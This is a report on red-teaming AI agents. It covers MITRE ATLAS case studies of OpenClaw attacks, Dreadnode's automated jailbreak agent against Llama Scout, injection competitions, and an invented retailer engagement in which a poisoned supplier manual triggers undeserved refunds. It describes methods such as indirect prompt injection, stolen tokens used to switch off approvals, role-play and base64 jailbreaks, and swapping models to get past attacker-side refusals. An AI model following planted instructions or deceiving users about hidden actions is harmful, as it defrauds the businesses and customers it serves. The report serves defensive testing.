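An attack-flow diagram shows the steps of an attack as boxes, with arrows from each step to the steps it makes possible. MITRE has a tool for drawing these diagrams, Attack Flow, which turns evidence from an incident into connected flows, according to MITRE's *Blog Posts* page. An Attack Flow file for the HiddenLayer case, *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, also records the date, the actor and the target.

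The ATLAS data records each of the four OpenClaw cases as a single sequence of steps. An analyst can combine the sequences into one graph by joining them wherever they share a technique. A choke point is a technique that many paths in the graph depend on, so a defence there blocks several attacks at once. Sundar says the team used the attack flow to identify choke points. MITRE's report does not list any techniques labelled as choke points, but it identifies the most common techniques as direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation and changes to an agent's configuration.

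The case studies show how far each technique extends. The table adds masquerading (disguising something as legitimate), which appears as often as configuration changes.

| Technique | Exposed page | Poisoned skill | Malicious link | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection (AML.T0051) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent tool invocation (AML.T0053) | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Modify agent configuration (AML.T0081) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
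| Masquerading (AML.T0074) | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The exception is DepthFirst's attack with a malicious link (AML.CS0050), which uses no prompt injection. When the victim clicks the link, a script in the browser opens OpenClaw's control page and makes it send its access token to the attacker's server. The script then connects to the gateway from the victim's own browser, which gets around the rule that only the local machine may connect. With the stolen token, it turns off the requests for user approval, moves command execution out of the container, and runs a command on the machine itself. The model never has to make a decision, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have stopped the attack.

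No technique in the table appears in all four cases, but each case includes tool invocation, configuration changes or both, so these are a good place to start testing. However, a common technique is not always necessary for an attacker to do harm. In the exposed-page case, O'Reilly had already read the access keys before he gave the agent any instructions, so blocking its tools would have prevented the root access but not the theft of the keys. An analyst therefore has to check what the attacker could still achieve on each path if the shared step failed.

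Suppose the retailer's red team finds that hidden instructions obtain a refund in 20% of attempts through a supplier's manual, 10% through a customer's email and 5% through a web page. If attackers made 100 attempts by each route, they would obtain 35 refunds on average. A filter that stopped 90% of the attacks through manuals would reduce the total to 17. A check on the refund tool that stopped 90% of all improper refunds would reduce it to 3.5. The team should test that check first, because a flaw in it would affect every route. The team should then look for a route to the refund system that avoids the check, as DepthFirst's script reached the command line without the model.

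Four cases are too few to show what attackers usually do, particularly as one researcher was responsible for two. The counts also depend on labelling. MITRE labels commands as tool invocation when the model runs them, but as AML.T0050 when DepthFirst's script runs them through the gateway. An analyst who used one label for both would find it in all four cases. A red team should therefore draw its own diagram of the client's system and use MITRE's as a list of things to look for.

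### Techniques aimed at agents

Configuration files can contain an agent's system prompt, information sources and tool settings. An attacker who changes one can send data to a different service or switch off a security control. The change can outlast the session and affect every agent that uses the same file. In February, MITRE described its mitigations for this technique as "Still Under Investigation", so a red team could not copy a recommendation from the report. One sensible measure is to keep the settings for approvals and isolation where neither the agent nor its scripts can change them.

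Planting instructions in an agent's memory (AML.T0080.000) affects later conversations, while planting them in a thread (AML.T0080.001) affects the rest of that conversation. A thread can have several participants, so one person's message in a shared Slack channel can change how the agent treats everyone else. MITRE criticises OpenClaw for storing web text, user commands and the output of skills in the same way, with no levels of trust and no expiry date. Attackers can also word an instruction so that the agent acts on it only when it receives a later request (AML.T0094). This gets around a control that blocks sensitive tools only during the turn in which the agent reads untrusted text, so a tester should continue the conversation for several turns after planting an instruction.

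Besides running commands, an abused agent can hide stolen data in the details of an ordinary action, such as an email or an edited document (AML.T0086), or delete files with a tool that has permission to do so (AML.T0101). A legitimate tool may return a poisoned document (AML.T0099), or the tool itself may be malicious (AML.T0110). A malicious tool can do harm before anyone uses it, because the model may read all its tools' descriptions together, and one description can contain instructions for using another tool. A red team should therefore examine the text that the model receives about each tool, which can be longer than what the user sees.

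Harvesting credentials through tools (AML.T0098) means getting the agent to search places where people leave passwords, such as shared documents, code and chat messages. O'Reilly did this and also read keys in the agent's own configuration, which is a separate technique (AML.T0083). Moving the keys into a protected store would take them out of the configuration file, but would not remove a password that an employee once posted in Slack. After either kind of theft, the client also has to cancel the stolen credentials, because they still work after the agent is shut down.

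Zenity says it contributed to the entries for credential harvesting, data poisoning and data destruction, and to one on deceptive web pages that bait agents into clicking (AML.T0100). The company's claim that agents need more than network monitoring is consistent with the HiddenLayer case, because the network traffic from an agent fetching a to-do list looks much like the traffic from an agent doing its job.

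### Demonstrations and attacks in use

ATLAS can label a case an "exercise" even if the people affected did not give permission. The 16 people who ran O'Reilly's skill had not agreed to take part in a test, although he only made their agents contact his server and then warned them. MITRE mentions no consent from the owners of the exposed agents either. A hired red team would have to reproduce the steps on its own OpenClaw agent.

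ATLAS also contains real attacks on agents' software. In 2025, somebody published a package on npm, a public software library, under the name of the email company Postmark (AML.CS0053). The package let agents send emails through Postmark and was harmless at first. Once it had more than 1,000 downloads a week, the publisher released a version that secretly copied every email to the publisher's own address. The agent and the model behaved correctly throughout, because the theft was in the tool's code.

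The label "incident" also needs checking, because a step that MITRE lists may not have succeeded. In July 2025, a GitHub user added instructions to Amazon's programming assistant, Amazon Q, telling it to delete users' files and cloud resources (AML.CS0047). The altered version reached users through an official update. MITRE lists data destruction as a step, but its summary includes a statement that the code failed to run because of a syntax error and affected no customers.

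Criminals may also have targeted OpenClaw users. MITRE rates publishing poisoned agent tools (AML.T0115.002) as Realized, meaning real adversaries have used the technique. The entry mentions OpenClaw's marketplace and cites an article titled *ClawdBot Skills Just Ganked Your Crypto*. This is a better reason to test skills early than the four exercises, which show only that the attacks are possible.

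### Gaps in the coverage of control layers

One criticism of ATLAS is that it lacks techniques for an agent's control layer, the software that decides which tools the model may use, when a person must approve an action and whose instructions count. Such criticism quickly goes out of date as ATLAS adds techniques. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports that the total grew from 66 in October 2025 to 84 in November.

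Later releases closed several gaps. The entry for configuration changes now explicitly covers switching off human approval, as DepthFirst did. In March 2026, MITRE added techniques that cover finding risky chains of function calls in an agent's configuration (AML.T0084.003), tool poisoning, and harmless packages that turn malicious after an update (AML.T0109). At the end of July, it divided tool poisoning into three kinds, based on whether the attacker corrupts the tool's description, code or output. MITRE also listed vulnerability scanning as a mitigation for the two software exploits in DepthFirst's attack.

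Other parts of the control layer still fit the catalogue poorly. ATLAS has techniques for discovering the markers that separate users' messages from other text, but in the HiddenLayer case MITRE classifies forging those markers as jailbreaking. Role-play prompts fall in the same category, although the remedies differ. A developer can remove forged markers from a web page before the model reads it, but this would not stop a role-play prompt.

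Microsoft's red team has reported agents deceiving other agents about their identity or permissions, and users receiving so many approval requests that they stop reading them. Most of the newer agent techniques are in entries AML.T0080 to AML.T0115, but none of these entries deals specifically with the first problem or covers the second. In the poisoned-skill case, the user accepted an approval request because the web address looked legitimate. MITRE records this as masquerading, which describes the false address but not the failure of the approval step. A red team that found the same weakness at the retailer would need to report that failure separately, or the retailer might block the address and leave the approval screen unchanged.

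## An automated red team: 674 attacks on Llama Scout

Researchers studied OpenClaw and built each attack on it by hand. Other red-team work is more repetitive, and security companies have begun to give it to AI agents. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent from their company, Dreadnode, in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*. One operator used it to run 674 attacks on Llama Scout, a language model from Meta, in about three hours. They report a success rate of 85%.

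### From a goal to a labelled finding

The operator types a goal in ordinary language, such as finding out whether a model will write ransomware. The agent picks a method of attack and writes a program to carry it out. In that program, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers, and a judge model scores the answer from 0 to 1 for how fully the target complied. The attacker model then uses the result to write a better prompt. When the attack ends, Dreadnode's platform records the best prompt, the answer and a severity level, and adds labels from ATLAS and four other frameworks. The operator can then ask for another method without explaining the goal again.

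Dreadnode offers more than 45 methods, and the Llama Scout test used three of them. Crescendo starts a harmless conversation and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) tries several wordings at once, drops the weak ones and develops the rest. Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP) is similar but links the wordings in a graph. The agent can also apply a transformation to a request, such as translating it, encoding it in base64 or wrapping it in a role-play.

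Older tools cover parts of this loop. Microsoft's PyRIT is a library of attack methods, transformations and scorers for people who write code. NVIDIA's garak is a scanner that sends a model many kinds of ready-made probes and checks the answers with detectors. Promptfoo runs tests that the user defines in a configuration file. With all three, a person chooses and sets up the attacks; Dreadnode's agent does this work instead. The agent reuses some transformations from PyRIT, which Dheekonda helped create.

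The platform assigns framework labels based on the type of goal and attack, without anyone examining what happened. Someone should check these labels, because Dheekonda and colleagues list AML.T0049 as supply-chain compromise, but ATLAS defines it as Exploit Public-Facing Application.

NVIDIA has built a similar tool for testing agents, AgentBreaker, which it presented in August 2026. According to SC Media's *Open-source tool makes red teaming AI agents up to 125x cheaper* (2026), AgentBreaker first maps the target's tools, then looks for weaknesses, tries to exploit them and adapts after each failure. NVIDIA's researchers found that asking an agent about its tools reveals a lot, especially if the tester asks several times, each time in a new session. When an attack fails, AgentBreaker uses additional models to generate ideas for the next attempt, so that it does not keep trying the same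 approach.

### What the 85% includes

The test had 68 goals, all concerning harmful content or bias, ranging from ransomware to a job advertisement in gendered language. Each goal could be combined with three methods and five transformations (one of which left the prompt unchanged), giving 1,020 possible combinations. Without the operator writing any code, the agent ran 674 of them and made 7,727 trials, an average of about 11 per attack.

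The 85% is the 573 findings divided by the 674 attacks. However, the platform classed only 401 attacks (59.5%) as jailbreaks, with 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. The severity scores may explain the difference. All 573 findings scored at least 0.3, and 152 of them scored below 0.5. If those 152 were refusals, the numbers add up exactly (401 + 20 + 152 = 573). The 85% would then include refusals, and 59.5% would be the better measure of how often the model did what the attacker wanted.

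Dheekonda and colleagues also give rates of 100% for Crescendo and GAP and 96% for TAP, but three such rates cannot average 85%. Perhaps the rates for each method count the goals that the method achieved with at least one transformation.

Two transformations, role-play and a false claim to be doing safety research, had a 100% success rate, compared with 80% for unchanged prompts and 75% for prompts encoded in base64. Dheekonda and colleagues take the 75% as a sign that the model has some resistance to encoded requests. It could also mean that the model sometimes failed to understand them, which Microsoft's red team has observed in small models.

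### Limits of the test

Llama Scout came out in April 2025, and Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* points out that a result on a mid-sized open model is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. The three-hour test also covered only a small part of Dreadnode's catalogue. Dheekonda and colleagues say a full assessment takes days with the agent and would take weeks without it, but they did not time human experts on the same task or test whether the agent chooses attacks as well as an expert would. The target was a model on its own, without customer records to leak or tools to misuse, so the test shows what Llama Scout will write, not what an attacker could do to a company that uses it.

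The attacking agent may refuse to work. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the model behind it sometimes treats the operator's goal as a harmful request, and that models with strong safety training decline sensitive subjects such as self-harm. The team therefore used Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to attack Llama Scout. Hugging Face had the same difficulty when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents. SC Media reports that the guardrails on Anthropic's models blocked Hugging Face's work, so the company switched to an open model it could run itself. A red team should list every goal its agent refused to pursue, or the client may think the team tested those goals and found nothing.

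Dreadnode published some of the dangerous answers in full, and Dheekonda confirmed that he had not coordinated with Meta beforehand. A team that can produce hundreds of findings in an afternoon needs to agree on disclosure before it starts.

### When a model keeps the score

Kimi was also the judge. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that model judges can invent things, exaggerate severity or count a hedged, partial answer as a full jailbreak. Their platform lets people correct the scores and then recalculates the totals.

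An automated attacker makes such errors more likely to matter, because it keeps rewriting its prompts to raise the judge's score. It may stop at an answer that the judge wrongly rates as harmful. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues also used automated attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), and they checked every success by hand to make sure that the attack had not merely exploited the scoring.

Even a fairly accurate judge can overstate the success rate when real successes are rare. Suppose the retailer's team makes 1,000 attempts to obtain a refund, and 10 succeed. A judge that recognises all 10 but also counts 5% of the 990 failures as successes will report about 60 successes, a rate of 6% when the true rate is 1%. People should therefore check the reported successes, along with a sample of the reported failures in case the judge missed some successes. For refunds, the team can check the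 payment records instead of using a judge.

### How precise a success rate is

Suppose the team has checked its results and found 12 real successes in 200 attempts. The rate is 6%, but another 200 attempts would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with the result. If p is the measured rate, n the number of attempts and z = 1.96 (for 95% confidence), its limits are

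(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The interval for 12 successes in 200 attempts runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. If the retailer then changes its assistant and the team gets 8 successes in another 200 attempts, the new interval is 2.0% to 7.7%. The two intervals overlap so much that the improvement may be due to chance.

A fraudster can try more than once. If attempts are independent and each has a 6% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. The limits of the first interval give a range of 30% to 66%.

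When no attempt succeeds, the team can still estimate how high the true success rate, p, might be. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. After 200 failures, the true rate could still be 1.5%, or 15 undeserved refunds in 1,000 attempts.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI security, looked for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that 1,000 attacks, randomly assembled from more than 60 published techniques, included no universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. This gives an upper bound of about 0.3% on the share of attacks assembled this way that are universal jailbreaks, but the bound does not apply to unpublished techniques.

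### Attempts that are not independent

The calculation for ten attempts assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Suppose an injection works 60% of the time in emails about returns, which make up a tenth of the retailer's email, and never works in other emails. The average success rate is still 6%. But a fraudster who picks a subject at random and sticks to it for ten attempts has only about a 10% chance of success, because the injection never works on most subjects.

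Results for Claude Opus 4.5 show this effect. On a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company, one strong prompt injection succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, those rates would have been 38% and 99%, so some of the benchmark's tasks were probably much harder to attack than others.

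An attacker that learns from failed attempts can succeed more often than one whose attempts are independent. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), an automated attacker had a success rate of about 37% in its first round against agents that manage customer records. Three independent rounds at that rate would give a cumulative success rate of about 75%, but the attacker's exceeded 85%.

Repeated goals also make a result less precise than it looks. If the 674 attacks on Llama Scout were independent, the 59.5% jailbreak rate would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But the attacks shared only 68 goals. If all the attacks on each goal succeeded or failed together, there would in effect be 68 observations, and the margin would be about 12 points. The true margin is probably in between.

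### Human competitions and what they count

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people attack AI models for prize money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Participants wrote part of an email, file or web page that an agent would read. To succeed, the text had to make the agent do something harmful, such as marking an urgent email as read. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to hide this from the user. A program usually checked the agent's actions, and a language model judged the answer.

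Participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Success rates by model ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

This 3.2% and Dreadnode's 85% don't show that machines are better attackers than people, because the two rates count different things. An attempt in the competition was one chat, while an attack by Dreadnode's agent was a series of trials. Dividing Dreadnode's 401 jailbreaks by its 7,727 trials gives about 5%. The competition's rate also depends on the denominator, since participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts for judging, and 12.8% of those succeeded. Even with matching units, tricking an agent into a hidden action is a different task from getting a model to write something forbidden.

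Participants could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which an outsider would normally have to find out. This made their task easier than a real attack, but having only one turn to influence the agent made it harder. Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind, rather than an estimate of how often real ones succeed. They also note that a few skilled participants had a large influence on the results.

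Gray Swan has repeated the competition, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. Gray Swan plans new scenarios for each round, so a lower rate may mean better models or harder tasks.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* combines results from its competitions and benchmarks. As of December 2026, the newest competition was from November and included 24 models. The share of successful attempts ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, an open model from NVIDIA. On the tracker's prompt-injection benchmark, attackers compromised Nemotron within 15 attacks 94.3% of the time, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on that benchmark, at 2.3%.

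The tracker also shows that only 1,179 of 4,508 participants ever succeeded against any model in a group of 26. A client whose small red team finds nothing should therefore consider that a different team might have succeeded.

| Test | What counts as one try | What counts as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scout (Dheekonda and colleagues) | A series of about 11 trials | A judge model's score | 59.5% or 85% |
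| Injection competition, 13 models (Dziemian and colleagues) | One chat | A harmful action, usually hidden from the user | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| Benchmark, Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | One strong injection | Getting past the safeguards | 4.7% |
| Benchmark on the tracker (iAfrica) | Up to 15 injections | A compromised agent | 2.3% to 94.3% |
| Random search, four models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*) | One assembled attack | Works on over three quarters of requests in a subject area | 0% to 6.3% |

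Claude Opus 4.5 appears in two rows, with 0.5% in the competition and 4.7% on the benchmark. Gray Swan organised both, but the competition figure includes every participant's failed experiments, while the benchmark used strong attacks.

Even the ranking of models can change with the type of test. Cisco attacked 15 models with single prompts and with longer conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that GPT-5.4 did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 against single prompts (attack success rates of 2.7% and 3.6%) but worse in conversations (24.7% and 16.2%). Settings also affect the results. Switching on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode cut its attack success rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%. A red team comparing two models should therefore use the same goals, judge and number of attempts for both,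 and record the settings.

### Adaptive attackers against fixed tests

A fixed set of attacks can make a weak defence look strong. Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

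Two of the defences try to keep a model's attention on the user's request. One marks the untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions, and the other repeats the request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against these defences as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept altering its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Repeating the request only emphasises the user's task, so an injection could get past that defence by presenting the attacker's task as a necessary step in the user's task.

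Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all. Their rates therefore do not show how often a fraudster with only an afternoon would succeed. To test a new defence, the retailer needs a team that knows how the defence works and has time to adapt its attacks.

### What people find that automation misses

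The evidence on whether people or machines attack better is mixed. Dheekonda and colleagues cite an earlier study by Pearce, Landers and others of 1,674 participants in 30 challenges, in which automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But people who write programs to attack a model may be more skilled overall, and they may choose challenges that suit automation.

Nasr and colleagues, by contrast, call existing automated attacks on language models slow and expensive, and say human experts routinely do better. They also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had always failed.

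FAR.AI's results suggest that automation and human expertise work well together. Its software could combine attack techniques faster than any person, and 1,000 random attacks found 63 universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 and 18 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Another 500 attacks, with experts guiding the choice of techniques, found 385 in Grok and 231 in Gemini.

Ordinary hacking contests show a similar pattern. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026) reports that in a November 2025 contest, the best teams with AI worked three to four times faster than those without it. But the only team to solve all 36 challenges was human, and the best AI team solved 32. These contests did not involve attacks on AI models, so they are only indirect evidence.

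Dheekonda says that skilled people are still better than his agent at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and new combinations of exploits. They also do better on systems that few people have attacked, where the agent has little experience to draw on. The retailer's assistant is one of these systems because it has its own tools and refund rules.

People also have to decide which findings matter. Dreadnode's platform rated 232 of its Llama Scout findings critical, based on the type of goal and the judge's score. These ratings don't account for the company that will use the model. For the retailer, a chatbot that can write ransomware is an embarrassment, since criminals can get the same text from Llama Scout directly. An injection that obtains a refund once in 50 attempts would cost the retailer money, so somebody who knows the business has to move that finding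 to the top of the list.

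## One engagement planned and reported with both frameworks

This engagement is invented, including the retailer, its software and every test result. The technique identifiers and the scoring rules are real.

The retailer's customer-service agent reads incoming email, searches a knowledge base and writes a reply. It can look up the sender's orders and refund up to €40 without asking an employee. The retailer allows a refund only if the warehouse has recorded a return or the courier has recorded a loss, but this rule appears only in the agent's system prompt. The knowledge base holds the retailer's own instructions and product manuals from suppliers. Suppliers upload the manuals through a web portal, and a program copies new ones into the knowledge base every night.

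### Worst outcomes and untrusted inputs

Like Microsoft's red team, the testers start from possible harm. The finance manager worries most about large numbers of undeserved refunds, and mentions that her department checks refunds only once a month. The data protection officer worries that one customer will receive another's order details. The head of customer service worries about dangerous advice on products such as heaters.

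The team then lists every place where an outsider's text can reach the model. The developers name emails, attachments and manuals. A tester who reads the order database finds a fourth, the delivery note that customers type at checkout. This note enters the model's input whenever the agent looks up an order. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, free guidance from a security non-profit, recommends making such a list, including tool outputs, before testing an agent.

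### Scope

The rules of engagement allow the team to attack a copy of the system that has invented customers and a payment account that sends no real money. The copy has the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and filters as the live system, and the retailer freezes them for three weeks. The model's provider consents to attacks through the agent but forbids heavy traffic on its servers.

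The team plays a fraudster who has a customer account and a supplier's stolen password. The retailer provides both logins, so the team doesn't have to steal one. The team has to mention this in the report, because a real attacker would need to steal the password first.

Both sides also agree in advance on the minimum coverage, as OWASP AI Exchange advises. The team will make at least 200 attempts to obtain a refund through each of the four inputs. If all 200 attempts through an input fail, the true success rate for that input is probably below 1.5%, which the finance manager can accept while the limit is €40.

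### Matching the stages to the tactics

NVIDIA says in its kill-chain article that it will connect the stages to other security models, but it does not match them to ATLAS. The matching below is original to this report.

| Kill-chain stage | ATLAS tactics | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Recon | Reconnaissance (AML.TA0002), AI Model Access (AML.TA0000), Discovery (AML.TA0008) | ATLAS separates what attackers learn outside the system from what they learn inside it |
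| Poison | Resource Development (AML.TA0003), Initial Access (AML.TA0004), AI Attack Staging (AML.TA0001) | Staging includes offline work that puts nothing into the target |
| Hijack | Execution (AML.TA0005), Defense Evasion (AML.TA0007), Privilege Escalation (AML.TA0012), Collection (AML.TA0009) | ATLAS defines Execution as running malicious code, but a hijacked model may only give a false answer |
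| Persist | Persistence (AML.TA0006) | A poisoned document can persist before any hijack |
| Iterate/pivot | Lateral Movement (AML.TA0015), Command and Control (AML.TA0014), Credential Access (AML.TA0013) | Stolen passwords can also be the attacker's final goal |
| Impact | Exfiltration (AML.TA0010), Impact (AML.TA0011) | NVIDIA places the encoding of stolen data under hijack |

The team uses the kill chain to put the steps of each possible attack in order. To use a poisoned manual, the fraudster has to learn that manuals reach the agent, upload one, wait for a customer's question to retrieve it, and get the model to call the refund tool. The retailer can then see that it could intervene at the upload, the retrieval or the payment. A list of ATLAS techniques would not show which step depends on which.

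However, the stages are too broad for comparing findings, because "Hijack" covers both a forced refund and a false answer about a heater. If the report also cites AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053), a security team elsewhere can look up other cases in which attackers misused an agent's tools and compare the defences.

### The test plan

The team uses ATLAS version 2026.07 as its catalogue throughout, leaves out the entries for predictive AI and orders the rest by maturity. It moves the poisoned manual attack up the list because it could cause the outcome the finance manager fears.

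| Test | Techniques | Maturity in ATLAS | Attempts | Success criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in an email | AML.T0051.000, AML.T0053 | Realized, Demonstrated | 200 | The payment record shows a refund against policy |
| Instructions in an attachment | AML.T0051.001, AML.T0053 | Demonstrated | 200 | Same |
| Instructions in a manual | AML.T0051.001, AML.T0053 | Demonstrated | 200 | Same |
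| Instructions in a delivery note | AML.T0051.001, AML.T0053 | Demonstrated | 200 | Same |
| Request for another customer's order | AML.T0051.000, AML.T0053 | Realized, Demonstrated | 200 | A unique string from an invented order reaches the tester |
| Flaws in the supplier portal | AML.T0049; ATT&CK T1595 and T1190 | Realized | Until confirmed | A tester opens another supplier's files |
| Requests sent straight to the refund service | None | None | 40 | The service pays more than €40 |
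| Ordinary questions about risky products | None | None | 3,000 | The answer contradicts the manual's safety warning |

The portal is ordinary web software, so the team plans that test with ATT&CK. The team scans for weaknesses (T1595) and tries to exploit what it finds (T1190). It adds the ATLAS number only so that all the findings appear in one list. Two tests have no technique, one that checks a control and one that looks for harm without an attacker.

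Before attacking anything, the team sends 50 honest emails, some with a valid claim to a refund and some without. OWASP AI Exchange recommends such a baseline because testers otherwise cannot tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked.

The team uploads its manuals through the portal instead of pasting them into the model's input, so it can tell if a manual fails to reach the knowledge base. Following the same guidance, it puts instructions both in manuals that should rank first for a customer's question and in manuals that should rank lower.

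### A complete finding

The third test produces the most serious result. The record below describes the mechanism but omits the wording of the hidden instruction, which the team hands over separately.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | A supplier's manual can make the agent pay an undeserved refund |
| Actor | A fraudster with a supplier's login and a customer account |
| Recon | The portal's public help page says that manuals feed the customer-service agent (AML.T0003) |
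| Poison | The team logged in as a supplier (AML.T0012) and uploaded a manual with a hidden instruction, which the nightly program copied into the knowledge base (AML.T0099) |
| Hijack | A customer's question retrieved the passage; the model followed it (AML.T0051.001) and called the refund tool (AML.T0053) |
| Persist | The passage stayed searchable for two days after the team deleted the manual (AML.TA0006) |
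| Iterate/pivot | Not attempted |
| Impact | Refunds of up to €40 for goods that the customer had kept (AML.TA0011) |
| Conditions | The email must concern the product in the manual; no earlier messages in the conversation |
| Versions | Agent 2.4.1, system prompt 31, refund service 5.0, the provider's dated model version, knowledge-base copy from day 6 |
| Result | 12 successes in 200 trials (6%; 95% interval 3.5% to 10.2%) |
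| Evidence | Model inputs, retrieved passages, tool calls and payment records for all 200 trials |
| Detection | No alarm; the monthly review was the first chance to notice |
| Severity | High before the fix |
| Fix | The refund service checks the warehouse and courier records itself; deleting a manual also deletes its passages |
| Retest | No refunds in 400 trials; the service also refused 40 direct requests |

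According to the logs, the search returned the poisoned passage in 80 of the 200 trials. Twelve of those 80 ended in a refund, which is 15% of the trials where the passage was returned and 6% of all trials. In two more of the 80, the model requested over €40 and the service refused. A fraudster could therefore approach a 15% success rate by writing a manual that better matched customers' questions, without improving the hidden instruction.

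The interval in the record is probably too narrow, because the team used only 20 different customer emails, ten times each, and all 12 successes came from four of them. A fraudster can keep sending the wording that works, and the success rate in the 40 trials of those four emails was 30%. That figure is probably too high, since the team singled out the four emails because they had succeeded.

At 6%, a thousand emails would bring in about 60 refunds, or €2,400 if each reached the limit. That is modest for a retailer, but the attack costs almost nothing to repeat and could run for a month before anyone in finance noticed.

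For the retest, the team first repeats the original 200 trials. The agent still calls the refund tool in 11 of them, and the service rejects each call. A tester who knows about the fix then writes new versions of the attack, which lead to 19 rejected calls in another 200 trials. The retailer has blocked the loss without making the model more resistant to the attack.

The team also sends 40 requests directly to the refund service for orders without a recorded return or loss, and the service refuses all of them. OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing such controls independently of the language model, and notes that a control that exists only in a system prompt does not hold against injection. The 40 refusals are stronger evidence than the 400 trials because the service applies a fixed rule that a programmer can read.

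### Why severity is hard to score

Security teams usually rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a number from 0 to 10. CVSS mostly reflects how an attacker reaches the flaw and what they can damage. But the same flaw does more harm if the software can act on its own, so OWASP has designed an extension for agents, AIVSS. It first calculates an uplift, U:

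U = (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T

AIVSS = (CVSS + U) × M

F is the sum of ten factors, such as autonomy, tools and memory, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. T is 1 if criminals already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. M is 1 with weak or no mitigation, 0.83 with partial mitigation and 0.67 with strong mitigation.

Suppose the team gives the manual flaw a CVSS score of 5.3. The agent gets 1 each for autonomy, for letting ordinary language drive its tools and for variable behaviour. It gets 0.5 each for tools, context, opacity and memory, and nothing for the other three factors, so F is 5. The uplift is 4.7 × 0.5 × 0.97, or about 2.3. This brings the total to 7.6, which puts the flaw in the High band (7.0 to 8.9), though it would have been rated Medium under CVSS alone.

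The result depends heavily on judgement. If another assessor gave half a point less on three of the factors, the total would be 6.9, which is Medium. Strong mitigation has a larger effect, reducing this flaw's score to 5.1, which is below the CVSS score that OWASP describes as the floor. No flaw with strong mitigation can score above 6.7. OWASP calls the value of 0.67 provisional and plans to adjust it as organisations report their experience.

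AIVSS also does not account for the measured success rate. A flaw that works in 1% of attempts and one that works in 90% can get the same score, and unpredictable behaviour raises the score even when it makes an attack less reliable. The retailer needs to know about the success rate, the €40 limit and the missing alarm as well as the total score. OWASP warns against averaging scores or using decimal differences to rank findings within a band.

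The OWASP AI Exchange criterion is instead whether the client can accept the harm, given how likely the attack is. An alarm that brings a fast response can make a risk acceptable. For indirect injection, likelihood depends on whether an attacker can alter the data unnoticed. Here, any supplier's login was enough to do that, and nobody checked the uploads. These facts give the retailer a clearer reason to act than the number does.

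### When a flaw deserves a CVE

A client may also ask whether the team will request a CVE number. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*, these numbers let several parties be sure they are discussing the same vulnerability. Only the retailer runs this agent, so a number would help nobody else. If the fault were in a refund plugin that hundreds of shops used, the team should report it to the plugin's vendor, and the other shops could learn from the CVE which version to install.

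Two existing records show how this works. One, in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, lists the versions of GitLab, a platform for software developers, in which an attacker could use prompt injection to steal the contents of a private issue. The other, in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, concerns Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, where a crafted prompt could bypass human approval and run Python code on the agent's machine. Installing version 0.8.5 or later fixes this.

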